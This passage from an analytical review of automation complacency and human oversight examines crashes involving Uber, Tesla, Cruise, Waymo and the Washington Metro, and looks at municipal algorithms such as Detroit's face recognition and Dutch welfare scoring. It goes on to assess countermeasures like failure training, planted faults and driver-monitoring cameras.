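The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The evidence is stronger than in most accident reports because the camera recorded where she was looking throughout the trip, including the long stretches when nothing went wrong. Moray and Inagaki's defence is hard to apply to her, since her main duty was to watch the road and the television show was not part of her job.

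Reliability explains this case less well. The NTSB cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, but this was an experimental system that everyone expected to fail, and it had disengaged itself about 19 minutes before the crash. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Boredom, or a belief that nobody would check on her, may explain her behaviour at least as well as trust in the machine.

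That belief would have been reasonable, because Uber's supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing its operators. The company had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash. NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did.

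### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla has millions of customers, who have neither the three weeks of training nor the job description that Uber's operator had. Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, and the driver must supervise constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and published its analysis as *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

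Investigators set aside 377 of the crashes because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not properly involved. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and less than two seconds in only eight. In a related set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of the drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

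These figures strongly suggest that many of the drivers were not watching, but they come only from crashes. A driver who looked up and braked in time would not be in the data, so nobody can calculate from it what share of Autopilot's failures drivers catch. Drivers without automation also crash because they brake too late, and the analysis does not include a matching group of them for comparison. NHTSA also could not establish a reliable crash rate, because Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device went off, and airbags go off in only about 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

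Another group of crashes supports the design view. In 111 cases, the driver seems to have turned the wheel enough to cancel the automatic steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Investigators studied 55 of these cases in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds later. This closely resembles the loss of altitude hold on Flight 401. In both situations, the driver or crew could still see the machine working and had little reason to suspect that part of it had stopped.

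NHTSA blamed the combination of inattentive drivers and a permissive system. Drivers had crashed even while passing Tesla's own test of whether they were engaged. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and then turned its own steering off, whereas competing systems let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. The regulator thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It described a ["critical safety gap"](NHTSA) between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings.

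Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also steers through city streets and obeys traffic lights, but legally it is still driver assistance. One of NHTSA's two investigations into it concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine. In March 2026 NHTSA extended the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles, and in July it was still asking Tesla for data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

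The regulator's other investigation, opened with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers offences such as driving through red lights. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication, counted 58 reports at that stage, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Neither investigation has produced a final finding.

A report that a driver-assistance system was engaged during a crash does not show that the system caused it. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal filings so heavily redacted that the public can learn little about what happened. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden the system. After a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, in October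 2026, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

Tesla says its system is far safer than human driving. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that the company appeared to have used misleading and incomplete statistics. Even a sound comparison would measure the car and its driver together, so it could not show how the software would perform if the driver stopped watching.

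### A train that the track could not detect

Trains have relied on automatic protection for much longer than cars. On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station (NTSB, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains*, 2010). Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train.

The Metro's train control system divided the line into sections, each with its own *track circuit*. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and keep the signal from reaching the receiver, so the system treats the section as occupied. A broken wire also interrupts the signal, so the system treats the section as occupied and stops trains unnecessarily but safely.

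At Fort Totten, the equipment produced a false signal that reached the receiver without passing through the rails in the normal way. The receiver could not distinguish it from the real one, so the section appeared empty even with a train standing in it. The system stopped sending speed commands to the stationary train and sent the train behind it a command to travel at up to 55 mph. It should have commanded the approaching train to keep its distance, as the NTSB later explained in a safety recommendation.

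The operator of the moving train was supervising automatic control, and nothing in her cab warned her. She applied the emergency brake before the collision. But a train on steel wheels takes a long way to stop. At 55 mph (24.6 m/s), with braking of 1.4 m/s², a plausible figure for a metro train in an emergency, it needs

24.6² / (2 × 1.4) ≈ 216 metres.

The Volvo in Tempe could have stopped from 44 mph in about 21 metres. The train operator was approaching on a curved line, and closer attention could have helped her only if she could see the stationary train from far enough away to stop. Until she could see it, her instruments would have indicated that all was well.

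Preventing the collision depended on the people who maintained the circuit. In 2005, the detection system had stopped detecting trains near Rosslyn station and they had nearly collided, so the Metro developed a better test. That test would have identified the faulty circuit at Fort Totten before the accident, according to Railway Track & Structures' *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA’s lack of safety culture*, but the Metro did not make sure that its crews used it. The manufacturer's maintenance procedure would not have revealed the false signal.

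After the collision, the Metro had its operators drive by hand, and it did not begin to restore automatic driving until December 2024. Driving by hand probably kept the operators more alert, but it did little about the fault that had caused the crash, because they still followed speed commands from the same kind of track circuits.

### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Nobody inside its cars supervises the driving, so they are the closest thing to a direct test of the view that better machines make up for the loss of human vigilance.

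*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared crashes on Waymo's driverless trips up to January 2025 with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same places. The Waymo data came from crash reports that federal rules require. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96 per cent rarer (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and airbag crashes 91 per cent rarer (76 to 98). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo.

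The researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The journal had the paper peer-reviewed, and outsiders can check the crash reports. But human crashes are harder to count because people don't report many minor ones. Researchers have to estimate how many are missing, and a high estimate makes the driverless cars look safer.

Insurance claims avoid some of this difficulty. In a 2024 study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. If claims occur independently, two claims are compatible with a long-run average of 0.24 to 7.2 over that distance, a reduction of 72 to 99 per cent, ignoring any error in the figure of 26. Waymo employees also co-wrote this study.

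Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has long studied the safety of automated vehicles, has objected that such results cannot show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. He is right about the mileage, since by the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 million miles without a death. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, which makes a higher death rate seem unlikely but does not rule it out.

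Independent research is more mixed. In 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding of the University of Central Florida compared the circumstances of crashes involving automated and human-driven vehicles. They found that automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations but more likely to crash at dawn or dusk and when turning. Their data combined several companies' vehicles and didn't include mileage, so it cannot overturn the result for Waymo. Waymo's result also doesn't necessarily apply to other companies' driverless cars.

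### What still goes wrong

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly identified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over, which is often the safest thing to do after a minor crash. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about 20 feet.

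A human driver would probably have known that somebody was under the car, or at least got out to look. Cruise's engineers had designed the manoeuvre to reduce danger, and the car carried it out as designed, but because of a mistaken classification. This was an automation surprise of the kind Sarter and Woods described, except that the car had no operator.

Waymo's problem with school buses was less dramatic but has lasted longer. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

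Waymo updated the software on its whole fleet by November 2025 and issued a formal recall in December. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but someone has to see and report a violation before a citation is issued. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is investigating separately.

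These violations would appear in a crash-rate comparison only if the car hit something. So Waymo's cars can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still break a rule that most human drivers know. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), a petition, alleges that Tesla's driverless taxis speed near schools, which would also go uncounted unless a taxi hit something. The regulator had not ruled on the petition when it opened the file in October.

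On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for a reply blocked traffic.

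The number of remote staff a fleet keeps busy is roughly

cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request.

Suppose 800 cars each need help once every two hours, and each request takes one person a minute to answer. Fewer than seven people would be busy on average, so an operator might have ten on duty. If a power failure meant that each car needed help every 15 minutes, the work would occupy about 53 people. With only ten, the queue would at first grow by more than 40 cars a minute, whereas cars with their own drivers would not have to wait for this help.

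### Where the checking goes

Removing the driver ends the kind of complacency that investigators found in Tempe. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over. Tesla began running a few Cybercabs commercially in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), of how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards.

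Unlike drivers, remote staff mostly respond to requests from the car, so they don't usually have to notice a problem on a display that gives no alert. Their work is closer to the decision experiments, in which people had to respond to every case. They may approve things too readily when the requests are frequent and nearly always harmless, as Mitchell and colleagues feared for users of AI agents. Crash counts don't measure how often that happens, so a company or regulator would have to compare the staff's answers with recordings of what was in front of the car.

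A larger gap is that a car requests help only when its software detects a need for it. Cruise's software misidentified the collision, so the car pulled over without waiting for a person's approval. In the missed-failure arithmetic, the detection rate for such errors is close to zero at the moment they happen, so safety depends on making them rare.

Companies and regulators can still find them afterwards, and it is their job to do so. Unlike drivers, they have recordings and the time to study them. But they can fail to look, as Uber did with its videos and the Washington Metro did with its track-circuit test. Calling all of this automation complacency would be a stretch, because Parasuraman and Manzey's definition needs a standard rate of checking, and nobody has set one for how often a company should review its recordings or a regulator should audit a fleet.

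Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. After the crash in San Francisco, Cruise's staff showed officials a video but did not point out that the car had dragged the woman, and some officials did not see that part. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise eventually admitted to filing a false report. In Washington, federal transit officials had no legal authority to oversee the Metro's safety, which the NTSB counted among the causes of the Fort Totten collision.

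## Automated decisions about city residents

City governments use software to score people, match faces and pick out addresses, usually with an official who reviews the result. One English local authority, for example, wanted to help older residents before they had a fall. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, which draws on five months of fieldwork there, describes the process:

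1. Software searches the notes that care staff have written about each resident for signs of risk, such as the word "fall".
2. A model uses these signs to predict whether a fall risk will appear in the resident's notes within the next nine months.
3. Residents who score above a threshold go on a list, and the authority removes anyone who has died, lives in a care home or is under 65.
4. Call-centre workers without clinical training phone the people on the list, ask them set questions and offer something suitable, such as an exercise class or a safety check of their home.

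Project team members often reminded one another that a person, not the software, decided over the phone what care each resident received. But residents who scored below the threshold never got a call, so the score was final for them. One practitioner suggested that passing the list to the call centre was already a decision. The team considered having somebody read the case notes of everyone on the list, or filtering the list in a spreadsheet, but neither would have found residents the model had missed. The model also predicts what staff will write rather than who will fall, so a frail person who rarely sees a care worker may have too few notes to get a high score.

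British and European data-protection rules restrict significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can often avoid the restriction by having an official approve each result.

### When the review is a formality

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) used *quasi-automation* to mean a process that is automatic in practice but includes a person as a rubber stamp. One of his examples is software that picks out airline passengers for police to search at a border. He cites an estimate that a European border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and doubts that officers get much longer to assess a computer's suggestion. According to testimony to Canadian MPs recorded on openparliament.ca, the review in quasi-automated processes takes three to five seconds.

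Wagner proposed seven signs to look for. A process is more likely to be quasi-automated if the reviewers:

- have little time for each case
- lack the qualifications for the task
- carry heavy legal liability if something goes wrong
- get little support with difficult or distressing work
- have to adapt to the system instead of the other way round
- cannot see all the relevant information
- lack the authority to change the result, or hardly ever use it.

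The last sign, how often reviewers disagree with the tool, is easy to measure but can mislead. If a tool is right in 98 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer will disagree with it only twice. A reviewer who overturned ten results at random would look more independent, but would on average overturn 9.8 correct results and fix 0.2 wrong ones. The rate of disagreement therefore means little unless someone has independently determined which results were wrong.

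Noticing an automated system's mistake is much harder in a city office than in a cockpit. A pilot who relies on a false reading will often find out within minutes, and is personally at risk. An official who wrongly refuses a benefit may hear about it months later, if the applicant appeals, and it is the applicant who goes without the money. Errors in the tool itself can last much longer. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, reported in 2018 that a risk-assessment system in Washington, D.C., had been in use for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. People had assumed that someone had rigorously validated it.

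### Whether officials defer to machines

In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people are more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. They gave participants a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

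The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background and had the same result. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc called this *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

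When they repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but also no selective adherence. They suggested that a recent scandal had made officials wary. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and civil servants may differ from the people in the earlier samples.

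These experiments tested for automation bias narrowly, by comparing how people responded to advice from a machine and from an expert. Someone who accepted both without looking at the other evidence would respond the same way to each, but would still have automation bias in the sense used in aviation research. The results are therefore good evidence that people don't defer to computers more than to experts, but weak evidence that officials check the advice enough.

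Selective adherence could also make decisions unfair even when the tool is fair. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 100 people in each of two equally large groups, and officials accept 60 of the wrong flags in the first group and 40 in the second. The first group then has 50% more wrongful decisions than the second.

Police officers seem to be selective in a similar way. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers like these might catch a recommendation that seemed odd, but they would probably miss a wrong one that fit their expectations.

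In other settings, officials have relied on algorithms too much or too little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) cites research on live face recognition in London, where police judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. He also cites evidence that American judges often override advice to release defendants and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

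Reviewers can also intervene in the wrong places. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which the people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations. The paper proposes measuring whether a different score would lead to a different decision about the same person. This would be useful in city offices, where the right answer is often unknown, because the measure does not depend on knowing it. It would show how much influence a score has, but not whether the influence is good.

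### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police ran an image from the security video through face-recognition software, which wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driving-licence photograph as a likely match. They arrested him in January 2020.

Police arrested Williams because of both the match and a photo lineup, although Green writes that they did so solely because of the match. A detective showed the lineup to a security contractor, who picked Williams out. The contractor had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft. According to *Facial Recognition*, by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan, lineups based on a computer match contributed to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology. The ACLU represented Williams, so it is not a neutral source, but its objection to these lineups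 is sound.

A lineup is useful only if the witness is unlikely to pick an innocent suspect. With invented numbers, suppose a witness picks the culprit 80 per cent of the time and an innocent suspect one time in six. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by

0.8 ÷ (1/6) = 4.8.

But face-recognition software chooses a suspect precisely because he looks like the person in the video. If the resemblance is so strong that the witness would pick him 70 per cent of the time even if he were innocent, the figure becomes

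0.8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.1,

and the lineup adds almost nothing, much like the UK flight-planning backup that repeated the main system's mistake.

Other checks failed too, according to the lawsuit Williams filed in April 2021. According to the ACLU's summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the detective misled the magistrate who approved the warrant by leaving information out of the application. The city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it. Each person involved could believe that someone else had tested the match.

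The city settled in June 2024. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* describes the new rules. Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result or a lineup that directly follows one. They may not hold such a lineup without independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime. ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) also requires examiners and investigators to fill in a report whenever they use a face-recognition search. Examiners must disclose anything that makes the search less reliable.

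These rules require evidence other than the match itself, rather than relying on officers to examine the match more closely. This is the right remedy when an honest, attentive person could make the same mistake as the computer.

The department also had to audit all cases since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. It must tell the prosecutor if the only evidence was a match or a match plus a lineup, according to ACLU (2024). The court can enforce the agreement for four years. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the city also paid Williams $300,000 and that he told reporters he would prefer the police not to use the technology at all. He knew about the error as soon as police showed him the picture, more than four years before the city agreed to these rules. The city had already changed some of its procedures after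 the wrongful arrest of another resident, Porcha Woodruff, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*.

### Welfare checks in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients on the risk that they were breaking the rules, and investigators called in people with high scores. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' impressions. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* obtained the model and published their analysis in 2023.

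The journalists changed one characteristic at a time and recalculated the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised it. They also found that the model used only the presence or absence of some of the caseworkers' comments, not their content, so praise could count the same as criticism. The model had been trained on the results of earlier investigations, and nobody had given it a rule to score mothers higher. If investigators had looked harder at some groups than at others, its scores would have reflected that.

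Even a careful caseworker could hardly have discovered this from individual files, because a woman's file does not show what score an otherwise identical man would have received. The auditors and journalists had an advantage because they could examine the system as a whole. Rotterdam's own audit office warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

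Results from investigations can also make a model like this look better than it is. Suppose a city scores 10,000 households, investigates the 500 with the highest scores and finds 100 breaking the rules, a success rate of one in five. If 5 per cent of the other 9,500 are also breaking the rules, the city has missed 475 cases, but it will not know unless it investigates some households at random.

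Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation. In early tests it wrongly flagged applicants with a foreign nationality more often than Dutch applicants, so its developers reweighted the training data, which corrected the bias on old data. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that when the city tried the model on incoming applications, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The city found this because it had decided to measure it, and it ended the project.

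### Can a reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed officials' discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence behind any of these approaches. In his view, most research shows that people cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong.

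If Green is right, a policy of human oversight can do harm as well as fail to help. A government can adopt a doubtful tool because an official will be there to correct it, and when the tool causes an injustice, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official. Wisconsin's supreme court, for example, accepted an imperfect risk score in criminal sentencing because it expected judges to use their discretion. Green would instead require agencies to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

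One objection is that officials do catch errors when they have enough time, information and authority. Green mentions a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues of child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The researchers could test this because a technical fault had made the system show some wrong scores, which staff were less likely to follow than correct ones. But the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reported that screeners in the same county were tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match the computer's.

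Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, provide the strongest evidence for the reply. They ran a randomised trial in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children reported as possibly abused or neglected. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half the families, chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years.

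Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The overall rate of investigation did not change, and the teams did not simply investigate children with high scores. They had been trained not to rely on the score alone, and they knew about the new allegation, which was not among the algorithm's inputs. Notes from their meetings suggest that with the score they no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

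In the trial, a combined index of six hospital measures improved by 0.05 standard deviations. This was only just statistically significant, and Grimon and Mills had not specified the index in advance. They also estimated that teams using the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because the trial could not include children whose cases were decided by the algorithm alone.

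The trial also compared teams with and without a useful tool. It did not count how many of the tool's mistakes the teams caught, so it cannot show that reviewers would make up for a bad tool. It also does not resolve Green's worry that agencies will use officials as cover. But it is close to what he asked for, because the county tested its tool and its reviewers together before anyone claimed that the arrangement worked.

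### How far the aviation findings apply

The findings on commission errors apply best to cities, since a city official, like a pilot who gets a fire warning, has to decide whether to act on what a computer indicates. The findings on missed failures apply less directly, because a city system usually shows an official each case it flags. The omission errors are mostly among people the system never flags, like the frail resident with few case notes, and officials cannot find these errors by paying closer attention to the cases they are shown.

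City tools are also much less reliable than autopilots. In Colorado, the authorities could expect to remove 48 per cent of children with the highest score, 20, from their homes, so a worker who read that score as a firm prediction of foster care would have been wrong more than half the time. At a score of 15 the risk was only 14 per cent, yet the teams seem to have discussed the scores without the percentages. An official could misread such a scale even while paying close attention to it, as Sarter and Woods found with cockpit displays. Nobody has yet shown that officials check less as these tools improve.

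In the inspection model, the less harm an uncaught fault does, the longer the best interval between checks. This suggests one reason to expect worse checking in a city office than in a cockpit, because a pilot shares the harm with the passengers, while an official may feel little of the harm that a wrong decision does to a resident. If the official feels only a hundredth of it, the interval that seems best to the official is ten times as long as the best one for the resident (the square root of 100). An employer could narrow that gap by giving officials more time for each case, which makes checking less burdensome, or by making them answer for errors. But Wagner counts liability without enough time or authority as a sign of quasi-automation.

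## What countermeasures have achieved

The four views lead to different remedies. If people stop paying attention to reliable machines, employers need ways to bring their attention back. If surprises come from the design, engineers should redesign the displays. If supervisors already check about as often as they should, making each check quicker would make it worthwhile to check more often. And if better machines make up for lost vigilance, the best plan may be to stop relying on a person to catch failures. A remedy's success is only weak evidence for the view behind it, because the same remedy can work for different reasons. A louder alarm, for example, would help a pilot who was confused as well as one who was distracted.

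### Handing the task back

The most direct way to renew someone's attention to a task is to make them do it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in three 30-minute sessions of a simulation like the one from 1993. For the first 40 minutes, all participants were poor at catching failures of the automation that monitored the engines. Then one group had to monitor the engines without help for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been monitoring badly had to do so. When the automation came back on, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than people whose automation had stayed on.

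Only 40 minutes of the experiment remained by then, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit would last through a working day. It is also unclear why people benefited. Ten minutes of doing the job may have reminded them that the gauges mattered, or simply given them practice at spotting a fault.

A smaller experiment suggests that switching between manual and automated control does little harm. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 young adults alternate between the two in ten-minute blocks. While the computer did one task, people tended to do better at the others, although this benefit shrank with practice. They did no worse when they returned to full manual control. With only six people in each group, however, a small decline in performance would have been hard to detect.

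Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation whose share of the work changes during the job. This kind of automation improved measures related to safety by about 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55) compared with a fixed division of work or manual work. The estimate deserves only modest weight because it comes from a conference paper by a single author. It may matter more that few of the studies could measure accidents, so most used substitutes such as how well people understood the situation, and that none measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

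On the design view, the drawback of handing a task back is that it adds another change of mode. A pilot who doesn't notice that he must now monitor the engines is in much the same position as the crew of Flight 401. Johnson likewise warns that people may fail to take over if the automation changes its role in a way they don't expect.

### Letting people see the machine fail

Ordinary practice does not seem to help. In flight-simulation experiments, up to 60 minutes of it did not reduce complacency. This may be because people who practise with a reliable machine mostly learn that it is reliable.

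In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tried training people on failures instead. They had 23 engineering students use the life-support simulation from Manzey's other experiments, with an aid that raised an alarm and then gave a diagnosis. They warned every student that the aid could fail. During training it worked perfectly for about half of the students, but for the rest it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenters made sure those students knew.

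The students then used the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80 per cent missed that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second missed it too. The first group had caught up after a single failure. The training had in effect let students experience their first failure where it could do no damage, which matters a good deal in jobs where the first failure may be fatal.

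But the training helped only with missed alarms. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards but didn't check more while the aid was silent. A trainer would therefore have to demonstrate every important kind of failure, which is impossible for the kinds that nobody has thought of.

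Telling people about automation bias has a similarly narrow effect. In Skitka's experiment with individuals and pairs, training that explained the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The training may have taught people to question the advice they saw, which would not help them notice a problem when the aid gave no cue to look for one.

Failure training should not be very expensive in aviation, because airline pilots already practise in simulators regularly. It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Bahner and colleagues tested their students straight after the training, but a pilot might have to remember the lesson for years.

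### Planting faults on the job

Airports repeat the lesson every day with software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was not real, if they reported it, or that they missed it.

People miss more of what they rarely see, so planted pictures are used to make threats seem more common than they are. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did.

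Planting pictures of weapons among the images that screeners check is one of the few remedies that organisations have used in real operations for years. It also produces a detection rate for staff at work, which is hard to get in almost any other job. But that rate covers only pictures that the software chose, and a screener who catches those might still miss an unfamiliar kind of weapon. It also doesn't measure how well the same screeners would do without the planted pictures.

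The inspection model shows when planted faults are worth having. In the example of the pumping station, with c = 1, L = 200 and f = 0.0001, the best interval between checks was 10 hours. Suppose the employer now plants a harmless fault about once in 100 hours (g = 0.01), and the supervisor loses P = 20 for every hour it goes unnoticed, perhaps through a smaller bonus. The interval that is best for the supervisor becomes

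T = √(2c/(fL + gP)) = √(2/(0.02 + 0.2)) ≈ 3 hours.

With planted faults, real faults do 70 per cent less damage, but the loss from time spent checking more than triples, so the total loss rises from 0.20 to about 0.36 per hour. Planting faults therefore makes things worse if the supervisor was already checking at the best rate, and helps only if the supervisor was checking too little.

The extra checking is probably worthwhile for baggage, since a missed bomb could do so much harm. The method is hardly usable in cockpits, except in a simulator, because no airline would show its crew a false engine fire with passengers on board.

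### Accountability and cameras

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as another way to give people a reason to check. In their study of 181 students, published in 2000, those held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

The result did not clearly extend to professionals. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and her colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and it made no difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Perhaps airline pilots already feel so accountable that the instruction added little. Or it may be that careful people both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case an employer couldn't get the same benefit by demanding explanations.

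Accountability can also expose operators to blame whatever they decide. In *Staying on Top of Automation*, Daeunert (2024) draws on his years as safety manager of Frankfurt's control tower. He writes that if an operator follows a bad recommendation, managers ask why an expensively trained professional didn't see the problem, and if the operator rejects a recommendation and things go wrong, they ask why the system was installed at all. Operators judged only on results can do little except guess which criticism they will face. Managers could instead ask what the operator checked before deciding, which is what the life-support experiments measured.

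In cars, a camera can help check that the driver is supervising the automation. It tracks the driver's eyes or head and sounds a warning if the driver looks away from the road for too long. Such a system would have repeatedly warned the driver of the Uber car in Tempe.

Drivers can still crash while watching the road. In a 2018 study, Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track for at least half an hour while following another car. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the experimenters had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities, but 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it.

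This result casts doubt on the hope of solving the problem by directing people's eyes. The drivers saw the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it, much as some participants in the 1990s simulator study may have done. A camera can discourage drivers from glancing at a phone, but it can't detect whether they understand that braking is now up to them.

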